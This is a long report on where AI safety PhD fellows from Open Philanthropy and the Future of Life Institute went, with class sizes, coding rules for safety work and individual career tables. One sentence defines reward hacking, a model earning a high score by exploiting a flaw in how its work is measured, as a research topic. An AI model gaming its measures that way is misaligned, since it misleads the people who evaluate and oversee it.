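# Career outcomes and retention of AI safety PhD fellows

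## The fellowships and the ways of counting an outcome

The Open Phil AI Fellowship and the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety are grants for doctoral students in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. Both aim to improve outcomes from advanced AI, and both pay a student's fees and living costs, so the student does not have to teach or work on a supervisor's grant to fund the degree. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, chose five classes of fellows between 2018 and 2022. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies, launched the Buterin fellowship in 2021 with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the first class began in 2022.

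Fifty-one people held one or both awards in the classes up to 2025. Neither funder appears to have published a study of where they went, so any account of their careers has to rely on personal websites, staff pages and grant announcements. Its results depend a good deal on how outcomes are counted.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Phil AI Fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees each year, from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, according to *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (UCSB GradPost, 2020), a notice for graduate students at Santa Barbara. Full-time students in any country could apply, with any research topic in AI. A year later, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) listed the same sums for up to five years, with possible renewal, and invited students who already had funding to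 apply if the programme's mission and community appealed to them.

Funding depended on each student's PhD timetable, so fellows in the same class could receive very different amounts. When they joined the 2022 class, Adam Gleave was in the fifth year of his doctorate and Erik Jenner had not yet started his. If a fellowship changes careers by giving students years of freedom, the two awards were not comparable treatments.

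Open Philanthropy selected fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI central to their research. This interest did not commit them to a safety topic. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* contains seven biographies, including those of Noam Brown, who had built a poker program that beat top professionals, and Chris Maddison, who worked on tools for inference and optimisation. Others worked closer to safety, such as Aditi Raghunathan, who wanted provably reliable machine learning, and Felix Berkenkamp, who wanted robots that learn without doing damage. None of the biographies names as its subject catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them.

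The next classes were just as mixed. In Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, while Smitha Milli worked on systems that better reflect human values. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, Cody Coleman was trying to cut the cost of producing leading models and Dan Hendrycks was trying to identify the components of safe AI. By the last class, the emphasis had shifted towards alignment, and at least six of the eleven biographies in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* mention aligning AI with human values, preferences or intentions.

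Retention means the share of graduated fellows who are still in safety work on a given date. The term fits quite a few of the early fellows poorly, because they had not entered the field when Open Philanthropy chose them. For them, the outcome of interest would be whether they entered it.

The figures below give class sizes, applicant numbers and awards. Each percentage is the class size divided by the number of applicants. For the first three years the percentages are upper limits, because Open Philanthropy gave only a minimum number of applicants.

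| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Share chosen | Award, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | under 3.9% | $1.135M |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | under 4.6% | $2.325M |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | under 2.7% | $2.3M |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | 1.3% | $1.3M |
| 2022 | 11 | not published | unknown | $1.84M |
| Total | 41 | | | $8.9M |

The sources disagree on two of these rows. For 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* gives four fellows and $1.0 million but includes five biographies: Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, gives five fellows and $1.3 million. Five is almost certainly right. The extra $300,000 is roughly what one more fellow would cost, so a late addition to the class may explain the mismatch, though neither organisation says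 so.

The gap is smaller for the 2018 class, for which Open Philanthropy lists $1.245 million and Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists $1.135 million. The lower figure is probably the original one, because University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, a news item about one of the seven fellows, puts the total at about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy calls all these sums estimates, since tuition and exchange rates change over five years. The amounts in its grants list add up to $8.71 million. Using its 2018 figure and Good Ventures' 2021 figure would make the total $9.01 million, but the difference doesn't affect any findings about careers.

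The $8.9 million total works out to an average of about $217,000 a fellow. Yearly averages range from about $162,000 in 2018 to about $291,000 in 2019. The 2022 average, about $167,000, looks low partly because FLI paid half the cost of five members of that class.

### The Buterin PhD Fellowship

FLI's fellowship offers funding similar to Open Philanthropy's but is meant for different students. According to Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, a fellow gets tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing. Shortlisted applicants can also be reimbursed for application fees to up to five PhD programmes. The award is for students who plan to work on AI existential safety, which means preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill humanity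 or permanently ruin its prospects. Current PhD students qualify only if they would otherwise have no funding for this work.

The current terms also apply after graduation. Fellows must agree to give to charity half of their pay from any job they take within two years at a company that FLI considers to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks) without pushing for strong binding regulation. The condition covers safety teams too, and FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

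Jones (2022) reports in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* that the first round drew almost 100 applications for doctoral and postdoctoral awards combined. An outside panel of 25 academics picked eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher, close to one in eleven applicants. That acceptance rate is much higher than Open Philanthropy's, although the narrower subject presumably kept many people from applying.

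In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 15 PhD fellows: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025. By October the list had grown to 17, as FLI had added Joie Zhang and Lisa Thiergart as a class of 2026. It had also moved Yawen Duan from the class of 2023 at Cambridge to the class of 2026 at Oxford. A count of outcomes can leave out Zhang and Thiergart, who have barely begun, and keep Duan in the class of 2023. FLI has since paused new applications. The 15 do not include holders of FLI's postdoctoral award or the five students named in FLI's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, a separate programme.

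Five people hold both awards: Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin and Johannes Treutlein. Open Philanthropy marks them with asterisks in its 2022 class and says the two funders split their costs equally. It calls them Buterin postdoctoral fellows, which must be a mistake, because Jones names all five among the PhD students. Counting these five only once, the groups of 41 and 15 fellows contain 51 people.

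### Destinations

A fellow's destination is where they work on a stated date. The destination categories combine the kind of employer with the kind of job, because the same company may employ one fellow to look for dangerous behaviour in a model and another to make the model more capable. A frontier AI company here is one that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

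- Academic post: a professorship, postdoctoral position or other research job at a university or public research institute, on any subject.
- Safety role at a frontier AI company: a job whose stated main task is to reduce harm or loss of control from AI systems.
- Capabilities role at a frontier AI company: a job whose stated main task is to make AI systems more able or more widely used.
- Safety non-profit or government body: an independent research or policy organisation that works on AI risk, or a public agency with that task.
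- Start-up or other industry: any other private employer, including a company the fellow founded.
- Still studying: the doctorate is not finished and the fellow has not left it for a job.
- Unknown: the public record does not show where the person works, or is too old to trust.

Some fellows don't fit neatly into one category. Maddison, for example, was both a doctoral student at Oxford and a research scientist at DeepMind in 2018, and professors often keep a part-time post at a company. The coder has to classify these people by their main job and note the other one. Company roles are harder to classify because many AI firms give researchers the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't specify the kind of work. The coder then has to judge from the person's website or recent papers, and two careful coders could disagree about the same fellow.

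A count also needs a rule for graduates who cannot be traced. Leaving them out without saying so tends to make outcomes look better than they are, because people with prominent posts are easier to find. Giving a range is safer. If six of ten graduates are in safety work, two are outside it and two cannot be traced, the share in safety work is between 60% and 80%.

### What counts as safety work

The type of job a fellow takes does not show whether they are working on the problem the funders had in mind, since a professor may study catastrophic risk or recommendation algorithms. The work itself must therefore be judged separately, and the two funders' documents suggest two ways of doing so.

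Under the narrow coding, work counts as safety work only if its stated aim is to prevent catastrophe from AI or to solve alignment. FLI's definition of existential safety research is a good basis for this coding. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, qualifies to the extent that it helps people judge whether the model's future behaviour could cause an existential catastrophe. Preventing self-driving cars from colliding and removing racial bias from software that predicts reoffending do not automatically qualify, though FLI says it values such work. Making AI systems more competent in general does not qualify either, unless it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

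The broad coding adds work on robustness (keeping systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability, fairness and AI policy, whatever the motive for it. It is closer to Open Philanthropy's practice, since the fellowship let fellows decide which research would be most valuable. Lydia Liu, a 2019 fellow, described her subject as the theoretical foundations of reliable machine learning with positive long-term effects on society. Her work would count under the broad coding but probably not under the narrow one.

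The narrow coding relies on how people describe themselves, and a researcher can add a sentence about catastrophic risk to a website without changing any experiments. The broad coding includes so much ordinary academic machine learning that a high score may be weak evidence about the fellowship, since many doctoral students without such an award also work on robustness or fairness.

A hypothetical career shows how much the result can depend on the way an outcome is counted. Suppose Mara wins a fellowship in 2019, in the second year of a PhD on how tiny changes to a picture can fool image classifiers. She graduates in 2022 and studies bias in medical software as a postdoc. In 2024 she joins a frontier AI company, on a team whose stated purpose is to catch language models deceiving their users. Two years later she moves to a team that trains the company's models to write better code.

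| Period | Work | Destination | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | robustness of image classifiers | still studying | no | yes |
| 2022–2024 | bias in medical software | academic post | no | yes |
| 2024–2026 | detecting deception in models | safety role at a frontier AI company | yes | yes |
| from 2026 | training models to write code | capabilities role at a frontier AI company | no | no |

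Mara's first job counts as a success under the broad coding but not the narrow one, and her current job counts under neither. In a 2025 survey, she would have counted as working in safety under either definition. A funder who looked only at 2022 and 2026 would miss the two years in which her work met the narrow definition.

### First jobs, current jobs and credit

The first job allows a fairer comparison between classes than the current job, because nearly every graduate has one and it comes at the same point in a career. But it also depends on the labour market that year. The current job is closer to what a funder wants to know, but older classes have had more time to change direction. Class year is a poor measure of that time because fellows join at different stages. Michael Janner had not begun his PhD when he joined the 2018 class and Raghunathan was in her second year, so the time should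 be counted from graduation.

Even a perfect record of fellows' jobs would not show how much the awards influenced them. The selection effect is the part of fellows' success that comes from choosing people who would have done well anyway, and it could be large when a funder takes ten students from more than 380. The counterfactual is what a fellow would have done without the award. For a student who already had full funding, as Open Philanthropy's rules allowed, that may have been the same doctorate with the same supervisor.

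## Where Open Philanthropy's fellows of 2018 to 2020 went

The 25 people in the first three classes of Open Phil AI Fellows won their awards at least six years ago, long enough for most of them to finish a doctorate and find work. Dated pages confirm the current jobs of eight of them. Four hold university posts, two work at OpenAI, one runs the AI company Cohere, and one works at Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Six of the eight are from the 2018 class, which had seven fellows.

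The other 17 fellows are counted as unconfirmed in the figures below because dated evidence for them is missing. They may still be in research, and many probably have a staff page somewhere. Until someone checks and dates those pages, the results for 2019 and 2020 are only lower and upper limits.

### Starting points

The 25 fellows came from eight universities. Seven were at Stanford, six at Berkeley, four at Oxford, three at MIT and two at Carnegie Mellon, with one each at ETH Zurich, Toronto and New York University. At Berkeley, Moritz Hardt co-advised Lydia Liu, Smitha Milli and Frances Ding, and at Oxford, Yee Whye Teh supervised both Chris Maddison and Aidan Gomez. The fellows' later careers therefore reflect the habits and contacts of a few research groups as well as the fellowship, so the 25 outcomes are not independent.

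Fellows who work on robustness today may already have been working on it when they won. Judging by the biographies that Open Philanthropy published, 12 of the 25 were already doing research that meets the broad coding, and another four were borderline. Only Milli, who worked on value-aligned systems, and Dan Hendrycks, who was measuring models' alignment with human values, clearly met the narrow coding, which counts only work aimed at catastrophic risk or alignment.

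At least eight fellows also had ties to an industry AI lab before the award, based on Open Philanthropy's short biographies. In the 2018 class, Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Jon Gauthier had spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI. In the 2019 class, Gomez was a student researcher at Google Brain, and Siddharth Karamcheti was finishing a year's residency at Facebook AI Research. In the 2020 class, Dami Choi and Stanislav Fort had each spent a year as a Google AI Resident, Alex Tamkin had worked at Google Research, and Ethan Perez had worked at both Facebook and Google. The count may be low because a short biography can leave out an internship.

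These ties make it harder to interpret a later company job as a departure from academia. They also predict little about where the fellows with a confirmed job went. Of the four with earlier ties, two are now academics, one runs a company and one is at a non-profit. The 2018 biographies of Noam Brown and Michael Janner, the two who went to OpenAI, mention no AI lab.

### Confirmed careers

The table covers the eight fellows with a confirmed current job and Felix Berkenkamp, whose last dated record is too old to confirm his current job. "Arguable" means two careful coders could disagree.

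| Fellow and class | Doctorate | First job on record | Latest job on record | Category | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan, 2018 | Stanford, 2021 | postdoc, Berkeley | assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon (April 2026) | academic post | arguable | yes |
| Chris Maddison, 2018 | Oxford, 2020 | assistant professor, Toronto | same (late 2026) | academic post | no | no |
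| Felix Berkenkamp, 2018 | ETH Zurich | research scientist, Bosch | same (April 2024) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Jon Gauthier, 2018 | MIT | postdoc, UC San Francisco | same (July 2026) | academic post | no | no |
| Michael Janner, 2018 | Berkeley | researcher, OpenAI | same (March 2026) | capabilities role | no | no |
| Noam Brown, 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | research scientist, Facebook | research scientist, OpenAI (July 2026) | capabilities role | no | no |
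| Ruth Fong, 2018 | Oxford, 2020 | teaching faculty, Princeton | same (July 2026) | academic post | no | yes |
| Aidan Gomez, 2019 | Oxford | co-founder, Cohere | chief executive, Cohere (September 2026) | start-up or other industry | no | no |
| Dami Choi, 2020 | Toronto | technical staff, Transluce | same (late 2026) | safety non-profit | arguable | yes |

Brown, Maddison and Gomez all had a research post or a company before they finished their doctorates, so no clear point divides their fellowships from their careers. Maddison's entry is his first main job after the degree, while the entries for Brown and Gomez are the jobs they took as students.

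Raghunathan's research has stayed close to what she was studying when Open Philanthropy chose her, which was machine learning that remains reliable when someone tries to make it fail. She took her doctorate at Stanford in 2021 and was a postdoc at Berkeley before joining Carnegie Mellon, according to the profile *Aditi Raghunathan* from AI2050 (a research funding programme run by Schmidt Sciences). In *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale*, a talk at Princeton, Raghunathan (2026) described three lines of work. One uses regularities in how often different models agree with each other to estimate a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data without needing the correct answers. Another trains a model to keep what it has memorised separate from what it has learned in general, which makes the memorised part easier to remove. The third looks for ways to make models more original in tasks such as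 scientific discovery.

The first two lines clearly meet the broad coding, while the third is closer to making models more capable. The narrow coding is harder to apply. AI2050 files her project under AI safety and security, but her examples of failures in its *Community Perspective* are self-driving cars that meet unexpected construction zones, medical systems that face new equipment, and biased recruitment tools. FLI's definition of existential safety would not automatically include any of these. Her group also studies reward hacking, a standard alignment problem in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is measured. A coder who read only the project description would probably answer no, while one who read only the group's current interests might answer yes.

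Open Philanthropy also helped fund her group's research after the fellowship, according to *Aditi Raghunathan*, a speaker biography from the machine learning conference ICLR. Her current work may therefore reflect that funding as well as the fellowship.

Ruth Fong also continued to work on interpretability. When she won the award, she told the University of Oxford that people need interpretable models to understand failures such as AI reflecting human biases, and that she hoped to bring a wider range of communities into AI development. She joined Princeton in 2021, and Princeton University's *Ruth Fong* lists research on understanding trained models, designing models that are interpretable from the start, and finding and correcting models' failures. However, she holds a teaching post and runs introductory courses. The broad coding counts her research in full, though it may take up less than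 half of her working week.

Gauthier has moved furthest from what he planned at the time of the award. He announced the fellowship on his website as a collaboration on more interpretable and robust language systems and on the short- and long-term risks of AI. As a student he did some work of that kind, helping to build SyntaxGym, a platform for testing how well language models handle grammar, and co-writing a 2023 paper on whether a model's judgement of a sentence changes with the text placed before it. The judgements were stable when that text was random but not when it shared the sentence's grammatical structure.

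In September 2023 he joined a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, where he models how people understand and produce language and uses the models to explain brain activity. Several of his recent papers examine what speech models represent internally, which a generous coder could call interpretability, but his stated subject is human language, so the table lists him outside safety work under both codings. A count of destinations would show his move from a PhD to a postdoc but miss the change in his research topic.

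Maddison is a professor at Toronto. On his homepage, he says he is interested in how the structure of real-world data shapes the abilities AI systems acquire in training, and in how to build AI for medicine and biology where data is scarce. Neither interest counts as safety work under either coding.

Maddison has still had some effect on who enters safety research, because he co-supervised Choi, a 2020 fellow. According to his list of former group members, Choi is a member of technical staff at Transluce, where another of Maddison's six former PhD students, Daniel Johnson, also works. The others went to Huawei, Isomorphic Labs, Magic AI and Thinking Machines. A count of fellows' own jobs leaves out their students, so it may understate what professors contribute to both safety research and AI companies.

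Choi's coding depends mostly on her employer because her title doesn't describe her work. Transluce aims to make AI systems easier to inspect, which fits the broad coding well. Whether she also fits the narrow coding depends on how directly her own projects address alignment or preventing catastrophe.

### Company careers

By June 2019 Brown was a research scientist at Facebook AI Research, according to Meta Research's *Q&A with 2019 Innovator Under 35 Noam Brown* (2019). He had not yet graduated. In a biography for a talk at the University of Maryland, he called himself both a PhD candidate at Carnegie Mellon and a Facebook research scientist. At Facebook he and his colleagues built CICERO, a system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy at human level.

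Brown then moved to OpenAI, and describes his subjects there as multi-step reasoning, self-play (in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself) and multi-agent AI. The Decoder reported that he was also recruiting for a new OpenAI team working on systems of several agents. In a Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) presented reasoning models, which use more computation while they answer, as a new way to scale AI beyond ever larger training runs. As background from his poker years, he said that the annual contest between research labs' poker programs had become a competition in scaling, and that his group's program lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015.

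This is a capabilities role that continues his 2018 work on strategic reasoning. In July 2026, Palazzolo still identified him as an OpenAI researcher in *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research*.

Janner joined the 2018 class with an interest in how machines could match people's flexible problem-solving. He says on his homepage that he works at OpenAI on large-scale language modelling, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. He also lists a teaching job at Berkeley in autumn 2022, so he probably joined OpenAI after that, and certainly by April 2025. His description doesn't mention safety, and he is coded "no" under both codings.

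Berkenkamp would be the easiest company researcher to count as a success if his record were newer. *Felix Berkenkamp*, which dates from April 2024, describes his work at Bosch, the German engineering company, as using a system's own uncertainty to keep it within safety limits while it explores. This is almost the same subject as in his 2018 biography. More recently, TU Darmstadt's *Alessandro Giacomo Bottero*, the page of a doctoral student working with Bosch, lists a 2026 paper on safe optimisation with Berkenkamp as a co-author. The paper doesn't confirm where he works now, because papers often appear a year or more after the work and co-authors may change employers in the meantime.

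Aidan Gomez co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, before he began his doctorate. His 2019 biography described a "humanist stance" on the risks of machine learning. He founded Cohere during his doctorate and finished the degree later. His profile on the website of OATML, his Oxford research group, dates his time there to 2018–2023.

Cohere sells language models to companies and governments. In September 2026 Gomez announced that Cohere had agreed terms to combine with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. The combined business would have more than 1,000 employees, and the Financial Times had reported in April that it would be worth about $20 billion. Cohere trains general models but isn't usually counted among the companies with the most capable ones, so the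 table puts Gomez under start-ups and other industry. If a coder treated Cohere as a frontier AI company, they would have to move him to a capabilities role. His safety codings would be the same either way, because his main job is to run a company that builds and sells AI.

Aidan Gomez, the CEO of Cohere, takes part in arguments about AI risk. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports his view that the risks are real but that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. The same month, he compared other AI companies' calls for a regulated slowdown to setting up a "state-sanctioned cartel" (BetaKit, *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez says Canada could become a data centre superpower*). Whether this helps or harms safety depends on one's view of the policy, and job categories don't record it. But among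 the fellows in the table, he may well have the most public influence on how governments treat AI.

### The sixteen others

For the other 16 fellows, the best evidence with a date is still what they planned to study when they won the award. The last column shows the broad coding of those plans.

| Fellow | Class | Doctorate | Subject at the award | Broad coding at the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
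| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | MIT | robust and reliable learning systems | yes |
| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | MIT | privacy, fairness and robustness in deployed systems | yes |
| Lydia Liu | 2019 | Berkeley | theory of reliable machine learning | yes |
| Max Simchowitz | 2019 | Berkeley | learning problems that unfold over time | no |
| Pratyusha Kalluri | 2019 | Stanford | interpretability and conceptual reasoning | yes |
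| Siddharth Karamcheti | 2019 | Stanford | agents that understand language and act safely | borderline |
| Smitha Milli | 2019 | Berkeley | systems that reflect human values | yes |
| Alex Tamkin | 2020 | Stanford | understanding and guiding general-purpose learners | borderline |
| Clare Lyle | 2020 | Oxford | theory of how models generalise | no |
| Cody Coleman | 2020 | Stanford | cheaper development of leading models | no |
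| Dan Hendrycks | 2020 | Berkeley | components of safe AI | yes |
| Ethan Perez | 2020 | New York University | systems that answer questions people cannot | borderline |
| Frances Ding | 2020 | Berkeley | reliable and equitable machine learning | yes |
| Leqi Liu | 2020 | Carnegie Mellon | inferring people's preferences from behaviour | borderline |
| Peter Henderson | 2020 | Stanford | robust decisions, and AI in law and government | yes |
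| Stanislav Fort | 2020 | Stanford | science of deep learning, with uses in physics | no |

Perez's case shows that a borderline mark can mean little. His biography doesn't mention safety or alignment, but it says he was looking for ways to train systems on questions that people cannot answer, which ordinary supervised learning can't do because it needs people to supply the right answers. How to supervise a system whose answers people can't check is now a central question in alignment research.

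Three of the 16 unconfirmed fellows are prominent enough that listing them without comment would mislead. People in the field know Hendrycks as a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, which describes itself as a non-profit focused on reducing societal-scale risks from AI (Center for AI Safety, June 2026), and Perez for safety research at Anthropic. They know Fort as a co-founder of AISLE, a cybersecurity company that Cohere, another fellow's company, has proposed to acquire. The tally leaves out these three links because they are general knowledge, without a dated page naming the fellow and the job to confirm them. If it counted them, Hendrycks and Perez would very likely fall into the two categories that look emptiest, safety non-profits and safety roles at frontier AI companies respectively.

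### The tally

| Destination | 2018 class (7) | All three classes (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Academic post | 4 (57%) | 4 (16%) |
| Safety role at a frontier AI company | 0 | 0 |
| Capabilities role at a frontier AI company | 2 (29%) | 2 (8%) |
| Safety non-profit or government body | 0 | 1 (4%) |
| Start-up or other industry | 0 | 1 (4%) |
| Still studying | 0 | 0 |
| Unconfirmed | 1 (14%) | 17 (68%) |

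Under the broad coding, two of the seven fellows in the 2018 class are in safety work, four are not, and Berkenkamp's status is unknown. Retention is therefore 43% if he still does the work he described in 2024 and 29% if he doesn't. Under the narrow coding, no fellow clearly counts as retained. Raghunathan's case is arguable and Berkenkamp's is unknown, so retention is between 0% and 29%.

Three of the seven fellows met the broad coding in 2018 and none clearly met the narrow one, so the class started with hardly any safety researchers, and it doesn't appear to have gained many since.

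The ranges for all 25 fellows are too wide to be much use. Under the broad coding, three are confirmed in safety work and five are outside it, so the share in safety work could be anywhere from 12% to 80%. Under the narrow coding, six are outside, two are arguable and 17 are unconfirmed, so the share could be anywhere from 0% to 76%. Counting Hendrycks and Perez as safety researchers under both codings would raise the lower limits to 20% and 8% without changing the upper limits.

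Three of the eight confirmed fellows (38%) meet the broad coding, but the eight are not a representative sample of the rest. They come mainly from the oldest class, whose biographies focused least on safety. The 2020 class, which includes Hendrycks, Perez and several people working on reliability, could easily look different.

The codings of these eight fellows have barely changed since the award. Raghunathan, Fong and Choi met the broad coding when Open Philanthropy chose them and still meet it. Maddison, Gauthier, Janner, Brown and Gomez don't meet it now, and their award biographies didn't meet it either, although Gauthier's own announcement of the award came close. None of the eight clearly moved into safety work from outside. If the other 17 fellows also kept their original codings, the share meeting the broad coding would be about 48% to 64%, depending on the four borderline cases.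 That assumption is based on only eight people, and Perez, who went from a borderline subject to safety research, is already a likely exception.

If the pattern did hold, it would suggest that who was chosen for these classes mattered more than anything that happened during the award, but eight careers are too few to establish that.

### What public career records leave out

Some outdated web pages look current. In June 2026, Stanford still hosted a page describing Raghunathan as a postdoc who would join Carnegie Mellon in autumn 2022. The page was almost four years out of date, but the error is easy to catch because she has several newer profiles. For a less prominent graduate, a search might find only an abandoned student page.

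Sources conflict on whether Maddison still works at DeepMind. His current homepage doesn't mention DeepMind, but his University of Toronto biography page, *Chris J. Maddison — Biography*, still listed him as a research scientist there in June 2026, and his CV lists a DeepMind post from 2018 to the present. *Chris Maddison*, a page in the third-party careers directory The Org, lists him as co-founding a company called Persistence Bio in November 2023 and leaving DeepMind in June 2025, though neither claim has been independently confirmed. An Oxford page that was still online in January 2026, *Chris J. Maddison*, describes him as a doctoral student who spends two days a week at DeepMind.

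In March 2026, the University of Toronto's statistics department listed him as on leave, without giving his location or the length of the leave. Professors take leave for many reasons, including parenthood, a sabbatical, or a full-time job at a company. The table lists him as an assistant professor because he gives that post on his latest homepage. If he were spending the leave at a company, a funder counting where people work would want to know.

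Janner's homepage had the same text in April 2025 and in a copy that another website took in March 2026. This is weak evidence that he still had the same job, because he could have changed teams or left OpenAI without updating the page. The later date in the table means only that the old description was still public.

Moves within a company are the hardest to trace, and they matter a great deal for this subject. A researcher who goes from improving a model's reasoning to testing it for deception keeps the same employer and often the same title. Brown's work, for instance, can be followed only because he gives lectures, journalists write about him and he recruits in public. Few company researchers are so visible, and those on internal safety teams may publish little. Public records probably miss moves both into and out of safety work, so counts based on them could be too high or too low.

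How easy a fellow is to find also depends on success and luck. Gomez appears in the business press every month. Choi's job is on record because her former supervisor keeps a list of where his students went, and a fellow doing the same work whose supervisor kept no list could go unnoticed. Fellows who left research for a quiet job, or for family or health reasons, are the least likely to have an up-to-date page.

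Job records also don't show how fellows divide their time, how much of the award they drew, or whether they advised governments or mentored others on safety. For example, Brown was working for Facebook by June 2019, a year into an award that could have run longer, and no public record gives the date of his last payment. A short questionnaire to the 25 fellows would answer most of these questions and would cost very little compared with the roughly $5.9 million that Open Philanthropy lists for the three classes.

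## Where the fellows of 2021 to 2025 have gone so far

The other 26 fellows won their awards between 2021 and 2025, and many have not had time to finish a doctorate. Recent pages show where six of them are: three are assistant professors, one runs a cloud computing company and two are still students. Collin Burns and Jesse Mu left their doctorates for OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, but no recent page shows where either works now. The remaining 18 are untraced.

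A page counts as recent here if its date or contents place it in 2025 or later. This is looser than the standard for the earlier classes, whose confirming pages all dated from 2026. A stricter standard would exclude most of the few careers that can be followed.

### Starting points

Ten of the 26 were at Berkeley and six at Stanford. Cambridge had three, MIT and ETH Zurich two each, and Carnegie Mellon, Oxford and the Swiss university EPFL one each. As in the earlier classes, a few supervisors worked with more than one fellow. Moritz Hardt co-advised Meena Jagadeesan as well as three of the earlier fellows. Jacob Steinhardt worked with both Jagadeesan and Burns, and David Krueger at Cambridge advised Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar.

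These fellows differ most from the earlier ones in what they planned to study. When they received the award, 18 of the 26 met the narrow coding, compared with two of the 25 in the first three classes. Fifteen of the 18 are Buterin fellows, who meet it almost by definition because FLI funds only students planning to work on existential safety. The other three are Burns, Langosco and Cassidy Laidlaw.

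Some fellows were already part of the alignment research community. Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner and Langosco had all worked or interned with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that studies alignment, according to the biographies Open Philanthropy published for the 2022 class. "Retention" therefore describes most of these 26 better than it did the class of 2018, because they had entered the field before they were funded.

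### Fellows with a record after the award

The table lists the eight fellows whose path after the award is at least partly documented. The codings describe their current work, or current research for the two students.

| Fellow and award | Doctorate | Status of doctorate | First job on record | Latest position on record | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns, Open Phil 2021 | Berkeley | left before finishing, almost certainly | safety researcher, OpenAI | briefly lined up to lead a US government AI body (April 2026) | unknown | unknown |
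| Jared Quincy Davis, Open Phil 2021 | Stanford | sources conflict | founder, Foundry | chief executive, Mithril, the same company renamed (August 2025 or later) | no | no |
| Jesse Mu, Open Phil 2021 | Stanford | graduated 2023 | technical staff, Anthropic | same (2024 or later) | unknown | unknown |
| Meena Jagadeesan, Open Phil 2021 | Berkeley | graduated | assistant professor, Pennsylvania | same (2025 or later) | no | arguable |
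| Tan Zhi-Xuan, Open Phil 2021 | MIT | graduated 2025 | assistant professor, National University of Singapore | same (late 2025) | yes | yes |
| Zhijing Jin, both awards 2022 | Max Planck and ETH Zurich | graduated | assistant professor, Toronto | same (2026) | arguable | yes |
| Yawen Duan, Buterin 2023 | Oxford, earlier Cambridge | enrolled | none | student (October 2026) | yes | yes |
| Jared Moore, Buterin 2025 | Stanford | enrolled | none | student (2025) | yes | yes |

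Burns is the clearest case of a fellow who left a doctorate for a company. He was about to start at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy chose him in April 2021. *Collin Burns on Alignment Research*, an interview from his second year, covers his paper on finding what a language model internally represents as true, without using human labels. In December 2023 he gave a talk as a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which OpenAI had formed that July because it thought systems smarter than people might arrive fairly soon (Burns (2023), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). OpenAI's biography of him for a later talk, Burns and Izmailov (2024), *Weak to Strong Generalization*, describes him as a former Berkeley PhD student and mentions no degree. He had started his doctorate little more than two years before the 2023 talk, so he almost certainly left without finishing it.

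Burns's work at OpenAI clearly meets the narrow coding. He worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measure whether it outperforms the weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Burns would therefore count as a success in a tally of first jobs, even though he gave up the degree the fellowship was paying for.

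Burns's current job is unknown, and his own page names no employer. He moved to Anthropic, and in April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites unnamed sources who said that the department chose someone else while it was still bringing Burns on board. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* instead says that he took office and left in less than a week, and that reports at the time attributed his exit to his past at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. On either account, he spent less than a week at CAISI.

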